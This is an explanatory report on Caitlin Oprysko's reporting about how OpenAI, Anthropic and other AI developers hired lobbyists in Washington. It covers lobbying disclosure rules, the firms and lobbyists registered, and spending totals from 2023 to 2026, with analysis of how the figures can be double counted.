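# Caitlin Oprysko's reporting on how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers built lobbying operations in Washington

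## Who is Caitlin Oprysko, and what can lobbying disclosures show?

Caitlin Oprysko is a journalist who covers the lobbying industry in Washington, D.C. For at least five years she wrote Politico Influence, Politico's daily newsletter on lobbying hires, registrations and spending. She moved to Bloomberg in the spring of 2026. While she was writing the newsletter, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, registered their first in-house lobbyists (lobbyists on the company's own payroll). Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her newsletters of November 2023 and March 2024 included items about those lobbyists.

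Those short items draw on public filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), the 1995 law that requires paid federal lobbyists to register and report. The disclosures the law requires from companies determine how far readers can check her reporting and how much anyone can learn about what AI companies want from the government.

### From Politico to Bloomberg

Oprysko comes from the Atlanta area and graduated from the University of Georgia. According to Chris Roush (2026), in *Bloomberg hires Oprysko to cover lobbying*, she worked on the social media desk of ABC News' Washington bureau before joining Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service, as a web producer in 2016. There she also followed spending bills and the farm bill from introduction to the president's desk. She later became a breaking news reporter and covered the 2018 midterms and the 2020 election.

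By January 2021, Oprysko had the byline on Influence. The January 20 edition, published on the day of Joe Biden's inauguration, is typical of the beat. *Forbes Tate adds a Republican* (Oprysko, 2021) reported that a departing Trump White House aide had joined a lobbying firm and would register to lobby.

Roush reported Caitlin Oprysko's move to Bloomberg on March 24, 2026, citing Lachlan Cartwright of the media newsletter Breaker. A week later Politico was advertising for a new Influence writer. It wanted someone who could get scoops on "K Street moves" (K Street is shorthand for Washington's lobbying industry) and find stories in routine lobbying reports and election filings, according to the advertisement reproduced in *Politico seeks an influence reporter* (Roush, 2026). Oprysko still covers lobbying at Bloomberg, where in June 2026 she published *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups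 and Big Tech*, on the companies and firms behind the growth in AI lobbying.

### The newsletter and its gaps

The newsletter Influence, abbreviated as PI in its text, mixes short news items with long lists. The edition of April 23, 2024 shows most of the format because it came out just after a quarterly filing deadline. That edition, *K Street isn't slowing down as clients look ahead to tax fights* (Oprysko, 2024), opened with a ranking of the twenty lobbying firms with the highest revenue, comparing each firm's figure with the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. Oprysko had confirmed the figures with all but one firm, whose revenue she marked as an estimate from Senate filings. Rankings of the biggest spenders and the largest single contracts followed. The next item, under the newsletter's "First in PI" label for scoops, reported that a veteran Democratic lobbyist had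 changed firms. After several more items, the edition closed with job changes, new political committees and an alphabetical list of new lobbying registrations.

Oprysko mentioned OpenAI at the end of one sentence in that edition, which listed fees received by Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm. OpenAI had paid the firm $80,000 for the quarter and appeared after a steelmaker, a college sports conference and an online retailer. A lobbyist at the firm also told her that AI was a "pervasive" issue across its clients. The edition did not cover what OpenAI wanted from the firm.

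Each entry in the newsletter's registration list consists of two names, the lobbying firm and its client. When a company registers its own lobbyists, the same name appears twice, as in "Dragos: Dragos", and a reader has to open the filing to learn who the lobbyists are and what they plan to discuss. The spending rankings include only the largest spenders. In April 2024, the twentieth name was the drugmaker Novartis, at $3.5 million for the quarter. Anthropic's total for the first quarter of 2026, after two years of growth, would not have made that list. A frontier developer could expand its Washington office for a long time before appearing in the rankings, so the newsletter's individual items are more useful for following these companies.

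The newsletter supplements the filings with comments from the companies. In the same edition, Oprysko noted that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had broken its own quarterly record by spending $7.6 million on lobbying. A company spokesperson told her the increase was mainly due to the timing of staff compensation and a higher stock price, which the quarterly report did not show.

Oprysko doesn't write every edition of Influence. Marcia Brown (2024) introduced herself as that day's host in *Anti-JBS group registers to lobby* and told readers that Caitlin would be back the next day. Daniel Lippman, another Politico reporter, shares the credit on many items. The newsletter also sometimes gets numbers wrong, so the filings are a better source for dollar figures. Politico has published a correction to lobbying totals that Influence had misstated for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in three separate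 quarters.

### Who has to register, and when

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) in 1995. A 2007 law amended it to require more detailed and more frequent disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the filings and explain how they interpret the law in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Filers work from this guidance, although it does not have the force of law. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

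The first test concerns the person. A lobbyist, for the purposes of the Act, is someone who

- works for a client for pay,
- makes more than one "lobbying contact", and
- spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official on a client's behalf about matters such as legislation, rules or federal contracts. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees and top officials in the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered. Lobbying activities include both contacts and the research, planning and coordination that support them.

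The second test is financial. An organization with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying or law firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying. These limits took effect on January 1, 2025, and the next adjustment is due on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. When OpenAI and Anthropic first registered, the limits were $14,000 and $3,000. Both sets of limits are small compared with the cost of employing a professional in Washington, so the 20 percent test will probably decide whether a frontier developer's employee counts as a lobbyist.

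Registration is due within 45 days of when the company hires or assigns someone to make more than one contact, or when that person makes a second contact, whichever comes first, provided the person meets the 20 percent test. The Clerk and the Secretary give the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a bill and contacts her local congressman about it on June 1, expecting to make no further contacts. Her employer does not have to register. If her supervisor then has her follow up on August 5, the employer must register, with August 5 as the effective date. A company can therefore lobby lawfully for several weeks, and sometimes longer, before its name appears in the public record.

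### What the filings contain

A lobbying registration contains little detail. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024), dated March 19, named one lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, and listed her previous posts in a House office, on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, at the Justice Department and at the Drug Enforcement Administration. The law requires registrants to disclose such posts from the previous twenty years. The company selected two general issue codes, for science and technology and for the computer industry, and wrote only "Artificial intelligence policy" under specific lobbying issues. The form also has fields for affiliated organizations that help to fund and direct the lobbying, certain foreign owners and relevant criminal convictions, but not for the registrant's own spending on lobbying.

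That figure appears in the quarterly report, which every registrant must file within 20 days of the end of each quarter (by April 20, July 20, October 20 and January 20, or the next business day). A registrant must file even for quarters in which it did no lobbying, until it terminates its registration. The report gives lobbying expenses (or, for an outside firm, income from the client) as a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000. It also lists general issue codes, the specific issues and bills, the lobbyists who were active and the parts of government they contacted.

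The report that Anthropic (2026) filed on April 20, 2026, the deadline, shows the kind of detail available. The company reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses for January through March. It listed seven lobbyists, including three new ones, one of whom had been a Senate liaison in the Biden White House. The subjects included export controls, data-center permitting, children's online safety, health care and military procurement, and the company reported that its lobbyists had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House Office.

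Disclosures can also be late in naming lobbyists. A company that hires another lobbyist after registering adds that person in its next quarterly report, and the Clerk and the Secretary acknowledge that the new lobbyist may legitimately make contacts before then without appearing on the public record. A newsletter that reports a hire when it happens can be weeks or months ahead of the filings, which is much of the value of items like Oprysko's.

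### What the filings leave out

The most serious gap for anyone comparing a company's lobbying with its public statements is that the report does not require registrants to say whether they want a bill to pass. They must describe the specific issue and may not cite only a bill number, because the public should be able to understand the subject from the report alone. But Anthropic's description for the AI OVERWATCH Act, "matters related to export controls and model distillation", could have been written by either a supporter or an opponent of the bill.

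The disclosures also don't break down spending by subject. Anthropic used three issue codes in that report (computer industry, science and technology, and defense) but gave one total for all of them, so readers can't calculate from it how much the company spent on AI safety legislation as opposed to its dealings with the military. Counting how often a topic appears wouldn't show this either, because the company pasted nearly the same list of subjects under each code.

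Companies that use the LDA's own accounting method, listed on the form as Method A, leave lobbying of state governments and grassroots campaigns that urge the public to contact officials out of their reported totals. Anthropic used this method. Under the guidance, a company that plans a federal and state campaign must count the cost of producing the plan but can omit the fees for the advertisements that carry it out. Two alternative methods use definitions from tax law and include state and grassroots lobbying, so two companies' totals are comparable only if both used the same method.

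Election spending is reported separately from lobbying. Registrants and their lobbyists report twice a year on their contributions to federal candidates, party committees and politicians' political action committees. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Donations to super PACs do not count toward the lobbying total.

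Policy staff who never register are not named in the filings, but their time may still count toward the reported total. A company using Method A must include every employee's lobbying time, including the hours an assistant spent on talking points, as well as expenses such as a chief executive's plane ticket to Washington. It can leave out work unconnected to a planned lobbying contact, such as research for a public policy paper. A company can also avoid registration altogether by the way it divides the work. The guidance gives the example of two lawyers at one firm who work for the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for that client on lobbying, and the other spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register for that client.

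The list of government bodies contacted also needs careful reading. Anthropic reported lobbying on procurement by the Department of War but did not list the department among the bodies it had contacted. The two may still have been talking, because conversations with career officials and communications required by a government contract do not count as lobbying contacts.

Finally, a higher total does not always mean more lobbying. Meta's explanation is one example. In another, Oprysko reported in April 2024 that ByteDance had attributed its record $3.8 million quarter largely to a one-time settlement of employee stock. Any company that pays its lobbyists partly in shares could see the same effect.

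### Counting the same money twice

When a company with in-house lobbyists hires an outside lobbying firm, two filings cover the same payment. The firm reports it as income from that client, and the company reports it as part of its own expenses. The Clerk and the Secretary say the company must include all payments to outside firms, even if those firms don't file reports themselves, and that its total should logically exceed what the firm reports. The company must also find out what share of its trade association dues is spent on lobbying and include that share in its total.

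For the first quarter of 2026, Oprysko reported that Anthropic had spent $490,000 on outside lobbying. That amount should already be included in the company's own reported total of $1.56 million, leaving roughly $1.07 million for staff, overhead, dues and other costs. Adding the two figures to get $2.05 million would count the outside lobbying twice. Her article correctly distinguishes the two kinds of figure for Microsoft, reporting more than $772,000 in payments to outside firms for AI-related work and nearly $2.4 million in lobbying "overall". Estimates of K Street's revenue from AI clients also overlap with the clients' own totals, so adding them would cause the same double counting.

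Adding up the outside firms' reports is correct, however, when a company has no in-house lobbyists, because it then files no report of its own. Separate legal entities can also file separately. Axios' *Meta tops big tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported $620,000 for OpenAI's for-profit entity in the second quarter of 2025 and another $150,000 for its nonprofit arm. Anyone who looked up only the for-profit entity's report would have missed about a fifth of the combined $770,000.

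## What did she report about the first OpenAI and Anthropic lobbyists?

Oprysko covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's first in-house lobbyists in the Influence editions of November 17, 2023 and March 20, 2024. The table lists the registrations she described in those editions, plus one that Bloomberg Law covered, in order of start date. On November 22, 2023, she also asked lobbyists what the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would mean for AI policy.

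| Registrant | Client | Lobbyists | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquia Group | Anthropic | Stoney Burke | January 23, 2023 |
| Tower 19 | Anthropic | Jed Bhuta | January 23, 2023 |
| DLA Piper | OpenAI | Tony Samp, Steven Phillips | October 2, 2023 |
| OpenAI | Itself | Chan Park | October 3, 2023 |
| Akin Gump | OpenAI | Ed Pagano, Reginald Babin, Hans Rickhoff, Casey Higgins | November 21, 2023 |
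| Anthropic | Itself | Rachel Appleton | March 19, 2024 |

### OpenAI registers

In *OpenAI registers to lobby*, the lead item in Influence on Friday, November 17, Oprysko (2023) reported that OpenAI had registered its first federal lobbyists. She thought this might signal a shift in how the company dealt with Washington. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that day, just before the newsletter went out, and she mentioned the dismissal in half a sentence.

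Two of the lobbyists worked for DLA Piper, a law firm with a lobbying practice. Oprysko identified Tony Samp as a former aide to Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, and as the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group. She gave no background for his colleague Steven Phillips. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a collection of disclosure records, lists no congressional posts for Phillips and three for Samp, two with Heinrich and an earlier one with Representative Nick Lampson. It omits the working group, perhaps because Samp ran it while on Heinrich's staff. DLA Piper's filings for OpenAI later listed four bills, including Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power and data.

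The third lobbyist, Chan Park, was an OpenAI employee who had joined in October as head of U.S. policy and partnerships. Before that he spent eight years in Congress, where he was an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee, then worked at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy and, from 2019, on Microsoft's lobbying team. Oprysko noted that Altman had testified before a Judiciary subcommittee in May. She also found that OpenAI was still advertising for a "U.S. congressional lead", and concluded that the company was adding to its lobbying team.

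DLA Piper told the government that it was lobbying on proposals and oversight affecting "the safe development and deployment of artificial intelligence technologies". Park listed AI research and development. The mention of safety doesn't show which side the firm took on any bill.

Wise (2023), in *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task*, confirmed most of this for Bloomberg Law a month later. He reported that OpenAI had not lobbied Congress before the fourth quarter of 2023, that DLA Piper started in October and that Park was the company's only in-house lobbyist. He gave only the month, so the dates of October 2 and 3 rest on Oprysko's reading of the disclosures. They are plausible because the law allows 45 days to register, so the deadlines would have been November 16 for DLA Piper and November 17 for OpenAI, and she described the filings as new on November 17. By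 then, OpenAI's lobbyists had been at work for about six weeks.

### DLA Piper and Altman's Senate hearing

DLA Piper was working for OpenAI long before it registered to lobby for the company. By the spring of 2023, the firm was helping Altman prepare for his Senate testimony. Brendan Bordelon, another Politico reporter, had revealed this a few months before the registration. Oprysko credited him in the item, and that day's newsletter lists him as a contributor.

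The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, so a firm can coach a witness without having to register. The gap between spring and October therefore does not mean that DLA Piper registered late, and Oprysko did not report any contacts between the firm and officials on OpenAI's behalf before October. The disclosures leave out the firm's help with Altman's first major appearance in Congress, but Bordelon reported it.

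Oprysko wrote about Samp again on December 6, in *Boston Dynamics lobbies up* (Oprysko, 2023). The robot maker had hired him in November as its first federal lobbyist, to work on robotics and its overlap with AI. She added that DLA Piper had launched a practice for AI and data analytics that spring, around the time it was preparing Altman. She presented the new client as part of an "explosion" of AI business on K Street.

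The same edition reported that a much smaller organization, the Center for AI Policy, had registered Kate Forscey as its first in-house lobbyist. The center, a think tank launched that summer, argued for federal safety rules on advanced AI. It had hired one outside firm, Ferox Strategies, at the end of August. That was about a month before OpenAI had outside lobbyists, and Forscey's registration came a few weeks after OpenAI had them.

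### What lobbyists expected after Altman's return

OpenAI rehired Altman on the night of November 21. The next day, Oprysko (2023) reported in *How the OpenAI ouster that wasn't is playing on K Street* that lobbyists felt no "additional urgency" in their work as a result. One person in the industry told her that the episode changed the "atmospherics" of AI policy more than it changed the discussion itself.

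A tech lobbyist told Oprysko that when members of Congress had talked about transparency and accountability, they had mostly meant the language models. The lobbyist now expected them to ask about the companies' own transparency and accountability too. Corporate governance was an obvious subject because the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had removed its chief executive without warning.

Oprysko's sources also thought regulators might look more closely at OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, possibly as part of a wider look at AI startups and their corporate partners. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Wise. The tech lobbyist noted that the two companies had always sent separate representatives to AI forums in Congress, but expected people to see them as "much more intertwined" from then on. OpenAI's only in-house lobbyist had come from Microsoft's lobbying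 team the month before. Oprysko had reported this five days earlier but did not mention it here.

Some lobbyists thought members of Congress might become more wary of Altman, while others thought he had come back stronger. The industry source said he had won the philosophical argument with his board. The tech lobbyist believed people respected him for being "seemingly transparent and honest" during the week, although OpenAI's board had said it dismissed him because he had not been consistently candid with it.

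These forecasts are worth fairly little. All the quotations appear to come from two people, and Oprysko did not say how many others she had interviewed. She granted one of them anonymity "to discuss fluid developments" and did not identify either person's clients. A lobbyist paid by OpenAI would have had a reason to play down the upheaval, and a competitor's lobbyist would have had a reason to encourage scrutiny of Microsoft, but readers could not adjust for either motive. The people quoted were also speaking within a day of Altman's return.

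The remark about urgency is the most credible, since lobbyists know their own workload. It also fits a year when interest in AI was already high. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted 566 clients lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 272 in 2022. The number of lobbyists they used grew from 1,552 to 3,410. Annual totals can't show whether anyone worked harder in the last week of November, but they suggest that most of the industry would have taken an interest without the boardroom crisis.

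The prediction about Microsoft held up. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company to provide information about their investments and partnerships. But the prediction was not difficult to make, given the size of Microsoft's stake, and the sources had said only that regulators "may" take a closer look. The prediction about corporate governance had no date or measure, so it is hard to say what would have counted against it.

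### Akin Gump joins DLA Piper

OpenAI was adding a second outside firm that same week. Akin Gump's registration for OpenAI gives November 21 as its effective date, the day Altman returned and the day before Oprysko's item about urgency. She could not have learned of the hire from the public record, because the firm did not sign the form until December 22. Wise reported the hire on December 26.

The firm registered four lobbyists. Ed Pagano had been President Obama's liaison to the Senate, chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy and, earlier, a senior counsel on the Judiciary Committee. Reginald Babin had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, until 2022. Casey Higgins had advised Paul Ryan, the former Republican House speaker, on policy and trade. Hans Rickhoff listed no government post. OpenAI gained lobbyists with senior experience in both parties, whereas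 the posts DLA Piper had disclosed were all with Democrats. Babin's background was especially useful because Schumer had himself taken up AI regulation, which he had said in July would be among the hardest tasks Congress had ever faced.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI hired Akin Gump in response to the crisis, though the date could suggest it. OpenAI had been recruiting for its Washington team since the fall and could easily have begun talking to the firm before November 17. Even if the crisis did prompt the hire, that wouldn't necessarily contradict the claim that nobody felt any new urgency, because Oprysko's sources were describing K Street in general and a single company in upheaval may well have behaved differently. Akin Gump described the subject of its lobbying only as "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence", with codes for computers, science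 and consumer safety.

### Anthropic registers

Anthropic signed its own registration on March 19, 2024. Oprysko (2024) led with it the next day in *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*, reporting that Rachel Appleton, who had joined the previous fall, would lobby on AI policy. Her summary of Appleton's career matches Anthropic's form, which adds titles and dates. Appleton was a counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2018 to 2021, worked in the Justice Department's legislative affairs office in 2021 and was then chief policy officer of the Drug Enforcement Administration until 2022. Oprysko left out Appleton's earlier job with Representative Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington State.

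Both companies chose a former Judiciary Committee lawyer as their first in-house lobbyist. Park's lobbying start date fell in the month he joined OpenAI, while Appleton had worked at Anthropic for several months before her registration took effect. An employee can do policy work for that long without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist. Oprysko doesn't report what Appleton did in those months, and the form doesn't show it.

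Oprysko reported that Anthropic had hired two outside firms before Appleton, "last January" (January 2023), "just as Washington was beginning to turn its focus" to regulating AI. It retained Stoney Burke of Aquia Group, who had lobbied for Amazon's cloud computing business, and Jed Bhuta of Tower 19. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes Aquia's founders as Republican and Tower 19 as aligned with Democrats, so Anthropic had links to both parties from the start.

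Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, counts Aquia's fees from Anthropic "since March 2023", two months later than Oprysko's date. Her date is better because federal lobbying records list January 23, 2023 as the effective date of both firms' work for Anthropic. Anthropic thus had registered outside lobbyists more than eight months before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had a registered in-house lobbyist more than five months before Anthropic.

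Burke and Park had each lobbied for a company that became a major investor in his new client, Amazon in Burke's case and Microsoft in Park's. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer when Park moved, but Anthropic hired Burke before Amazon announced its investment in September 2023.

When Oprysko asked Anthropic what the lobbying was for, spokesperson Jennifer Martinez told her that the company wanted to tell policymakers and civil society what it was seeing "at the frontier" and so "help promote the development of safe and reliable AI systems". Her answer was more detailed than the registration, which lists AI policy as the only specific issue. But Martinez didn't name any bill or rule that Anthropic supported or opposed, and there is none in Oprysko's item.

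### How much did Anthropic pay in 2023?

Oprysko reported that Anthropic paid the two firms $280,000 in 2023. The Washington Examiner later put the company's lobbying spending for that year at $210,000 without explaining how it reached the figure. Because Anthropic had no in-house lobbyist yet, it filed no total of its own, and the two firms' reports are the public record of what it spent.

The way Anthropic hired the firms may account for the $70,000 difference. Tower 19 registered its client as "Aquia Group on behalf of Anthropic, PBC", which suggests that it was Aquia's subcontractor. If Aquia reported the whole fee as income and passed part of it to Tower 19, adding the two firms' reports would count Tower 19's share twice, and $280,000 would be too high. This is only a possible explanation, since neither article breaks its figure down by firm.

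The lower figure isn't clearly more accurate, because the Washington Examiner article reports numbers carelessly, at one point describing quarterly spending as monthly. Oprysko's $280,000 is best read as the total the two firms reported, which may be more than Anthropic paid.

Either amount was small compared with what Meta and Microsoft spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023 alone, which was $5.1 million and $2.3 million respectively, according to Axios (2023). Oprysko wrote that Anthropic's $280,000 was "sure to skyrocket" in 2024 as policymakers scrambled to set up guardrails for AI. Anthropic's own reports for that year, as listed by LegiList, add up to $720,000.

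## How large did the operations become, and what did they lobby on?

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending more than $1 million a quarter on federal lobbying. Each had spent less than $300,000 in all of 2023. The table gives each company's disclosed total, including outside fees. Anthropic's figure for 2023 combines what its two outside firms reported.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
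|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on lobbying in 2024. Anthropic caught up in 2025 and was well ahead in the first half of 2026.

### How reliable are the totals?

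OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024). That figure covers a single quarter because the company only began lobbying that October. According to the website PowerMap (2026), OpenAI's spending rose 577 percent in 2024, but that compares three months with twelve. OpenAI spent an average of $440,000 per quarter in 2024, about 70 percent more than in its first quarter of lobbying.

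The $1.76 million figure for OpenAI's 2024 spending also comes from PowerMap, which makes mistakes. It puts Meta's 2024 spending at $26.29 million, the same amount that the political reform group Issue One found for 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The OpenAI figure is better supported, because Issue One found that OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025, up roughly 70 percent, which implies about $1.75 million in 2024.

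Anthropic's $720,000 for 2024 is the sum of its own quarterly reports, so it already includes outside fees. The $3.1 million for 2025 comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported a higher total of just over $5.1 million from 2023 through 2025, but its figure for 2023 and the table's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to only about $4 million. The newspaper probably added outside fees to company totals that already included them. Its figure for the third quarter of 2025, $1.18 million, is also higher than the $1.01 million that Legis1 found in Anthropic's report.

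Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up 344 percent from $360,000 a year earlier. That percentage was calculated from a rounded total, and the unrounded total gives an increase of 333 percent. OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million over the same period, according to Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026).

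Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) both cite CNBC for the second-quarter figures. The Next Web's headline is right about Anthropic, which outspent the chipmaker Nvidia, but wrong about OpenAI, which spent $1.2 million, slightly less than Nvidia's $1.25 million.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined on lobbying in the third quarter, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. The news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published it on October 21, the day after third-quarter reports were due.

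POGO's 23 percent growth figure is plausible, but its $7.5 million total for the third quarter looks too high. Together, those figures imply about $6.1 million in the second quarter, when the three companies reported a total of $4.42 million. POGO may have counted outside fees twice. If the companies' reported spending also grew by 23 percent, it was about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

### How do they compare with Meta and smaller developers?

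Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, about four and a half times as much as Anthropic and seven times as much as OpenAI. Munis reported that this was about $900,000 less than Meta had spent a year earlier. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, three times Anthropic's total. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, almost the same as the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

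The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023, when Meta spent $19.3 million, around seventy times as much as either AI company. But Meta also lobbies on subjects that matter much less to the other two, such as encryption and cross-border data flows, so the totals are a poor guide to how much each company spends on AI policy.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together used 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026). Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of the first-quarter total.

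The scale of lobbying is harder to determine for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, listed nine companies' spending for the first quarter of 2026. Neither developer is on the list, though this does not mean they spent nothing. The list includes $190,000 for X, Musk's social network, but that is not a figure for xAI's lobbying.

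### Did Anthropic's spending skyrocket?

Oprysko was referring to the $280,000 in outside fees when she wrote in March 2024 that Anthropic's spending was "sure to skyrocket" that year. PowerMap calculates a 157 percent increase from that amount to the $720,000 for 2024. But the 2024 total also includes in-house lobbying costs, which Anthropic did not have to report in 2023.

By a rough estimate, Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms somewhat less than $500,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. The Washington Examiner reported in early 2026 that the company had paid Aquia Group and Continental Strategy nearly $1 million since 2023, and Tower 19 about $250,000. Subtracting the $280,000 for 2023 leaves a little under $1 million for the two years. The estimate excludes firms that Anthropic hired in the last weeks of 2025, which would not have earned much by then. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* lists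 $240,000 in fees to Aquia across four filings, the latest from January 2026, an average of $60,000 each.

On this estimate, Anthropic paid outside firms about 70 percent more per year in 2024 and 2025, on average, than in 2023. Oprysko was right that spending would rise sharply. But she had added up the fees of outside firms, and Anthropic spent $3.8 million in total over those two years, so roughly three-quarters of the money went to staff and other costs. Outside fees rose sharply later. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000, about as much as its yearly average for 2024 and 2025.

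### Oprysko's June 2026 article

The $490,000 figure comes from Oprysko's June 24, 2026, article for Bloomberg, her broadest account of AI lobbying. She reported that lobbying firms had earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter, up 36 percent from a year earlier. More than 100 clients had hired lobbyists for the first time. The figures came from an analysis by Bloomberg Government, the company's policy news and data service.

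Anthropic ranked fourth among clients by spending on outside firms. These firms received 31 percent of Anthropic's $1.56 million total and 32 percent of OpenAI's $1.02 million, or $330,000. The remainder was about $1.07 million at Anthropic and $690,000 at OpenAI. Anthropic spent about 50 percent more than OpenAI on both outside firms and the rest of its lobbying.

Coretsu, a little-known startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000, second only to Microsoft. Other newcomers spent far less. The drone maker Lucid Bots paid one firm $30,000, and the chatbot company Character AI paid Hogan Lovells $40,000.

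Many of the new clients wanted introductions to procurement officials so they could win government contracts, or wanted to know what Washington was planning, rather than to pass or stop a particular bill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Oprysko that a year earlier companies had been lobbying on AI "in the abstract". Now they had specific government actions to respond to, including a cybersecurity executive order and a ban on Anthropic giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models.

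Lobbyists also told her that public opinion was becoming a larger part of their work. She cited a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their area. Most fights over data centers were at the state and local level, but Alex Vogel, whose firm represents Nvidia, predicted a "renewed push for the federal side". Bruce Mehlman's firm earned the most from AI work, more than $2.5 million in the quarter. He expected AI and China policy to be the best chances for bipartisan legislation in 2027 and 2028.

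Everyone making these predictions sells lobbying services. Hoefer's remark that "sitting it out is the expensive option" is also an argument for hiring his firm. Revenue growth is better evidence of demand, although the $53 million figure also calls for caution.

*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, an earlier Bloomberg Government analysis that Oprysko did not write, reported almost $130 million in AI-related revenue for 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. But if the later figure of $53 million was a 36 percent increase, firms must have earned about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than that record. The two analyses must have counted differently, so the difference between $37.2 million and $53 million does not measure three months' growth. Their year-on-year increases are much closer, at 38 percent in the earlier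 analysis and 36 percent in the later one.

The earlier analysis added up the income that outside firms reported on filings containing any of several dozen keywords, including "robotics", "autonomous vehicles" and "smart glasses". The total could therefore include the whole fee of a client that lobbied mostly on taxes. The analysis left out in-house lobbying and advice from firms that had not registered to lobby for a client. Oprysko's article doesn't describe the method behind the $53 million.

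### Who else did they hire?

OpenAI added a third outside firm, Hogan Lovells, weeks after Akin Gump. Hogan Lovells' registration took effect on January 11, 2024, and named Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator from Minnesota. The firm listed AI "research and deployment" as its subject and added the issue code for copyright, patents and trademarks, which Akin Gump had not used.

Miller Strategies registered next, effective November 11, 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its lobbyists for OpenAI were its founder, Jeffrey Miller, and Jonathan Hiler, who had been Vice President Mike Pence's director of legislative affairs and had worked for Senator Tom Cotton. The firm listed the same issue codes, plus energy. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted better access to the incoming administration, but the registration gives no reason for the hire.

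Anthropic's turn toward Republican firms is clearer. Republican lobbyists founded Continental Strategy. In the last quarter of 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and of retaining liberal staff to lobby for the Biden administration's AI agenda, the Washington Examiner reported. Fierce Government Relations' registration for Anthropic took effect on November 1, 2025, and listed six lobbyists, including Patrick Clifton, who worked in the White House during Trump's first term. The firm planned to lobby on the administration's AI Action Plan, AI safety and governance, export controls, and energy generation and permitting.

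Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid followed on December 17. Two of its four lobbyists had held senior jobs with Republican members of Congress. One of them, David Peluso, had been chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, as had Anthropic's in-house lobbyist Jared Powell.

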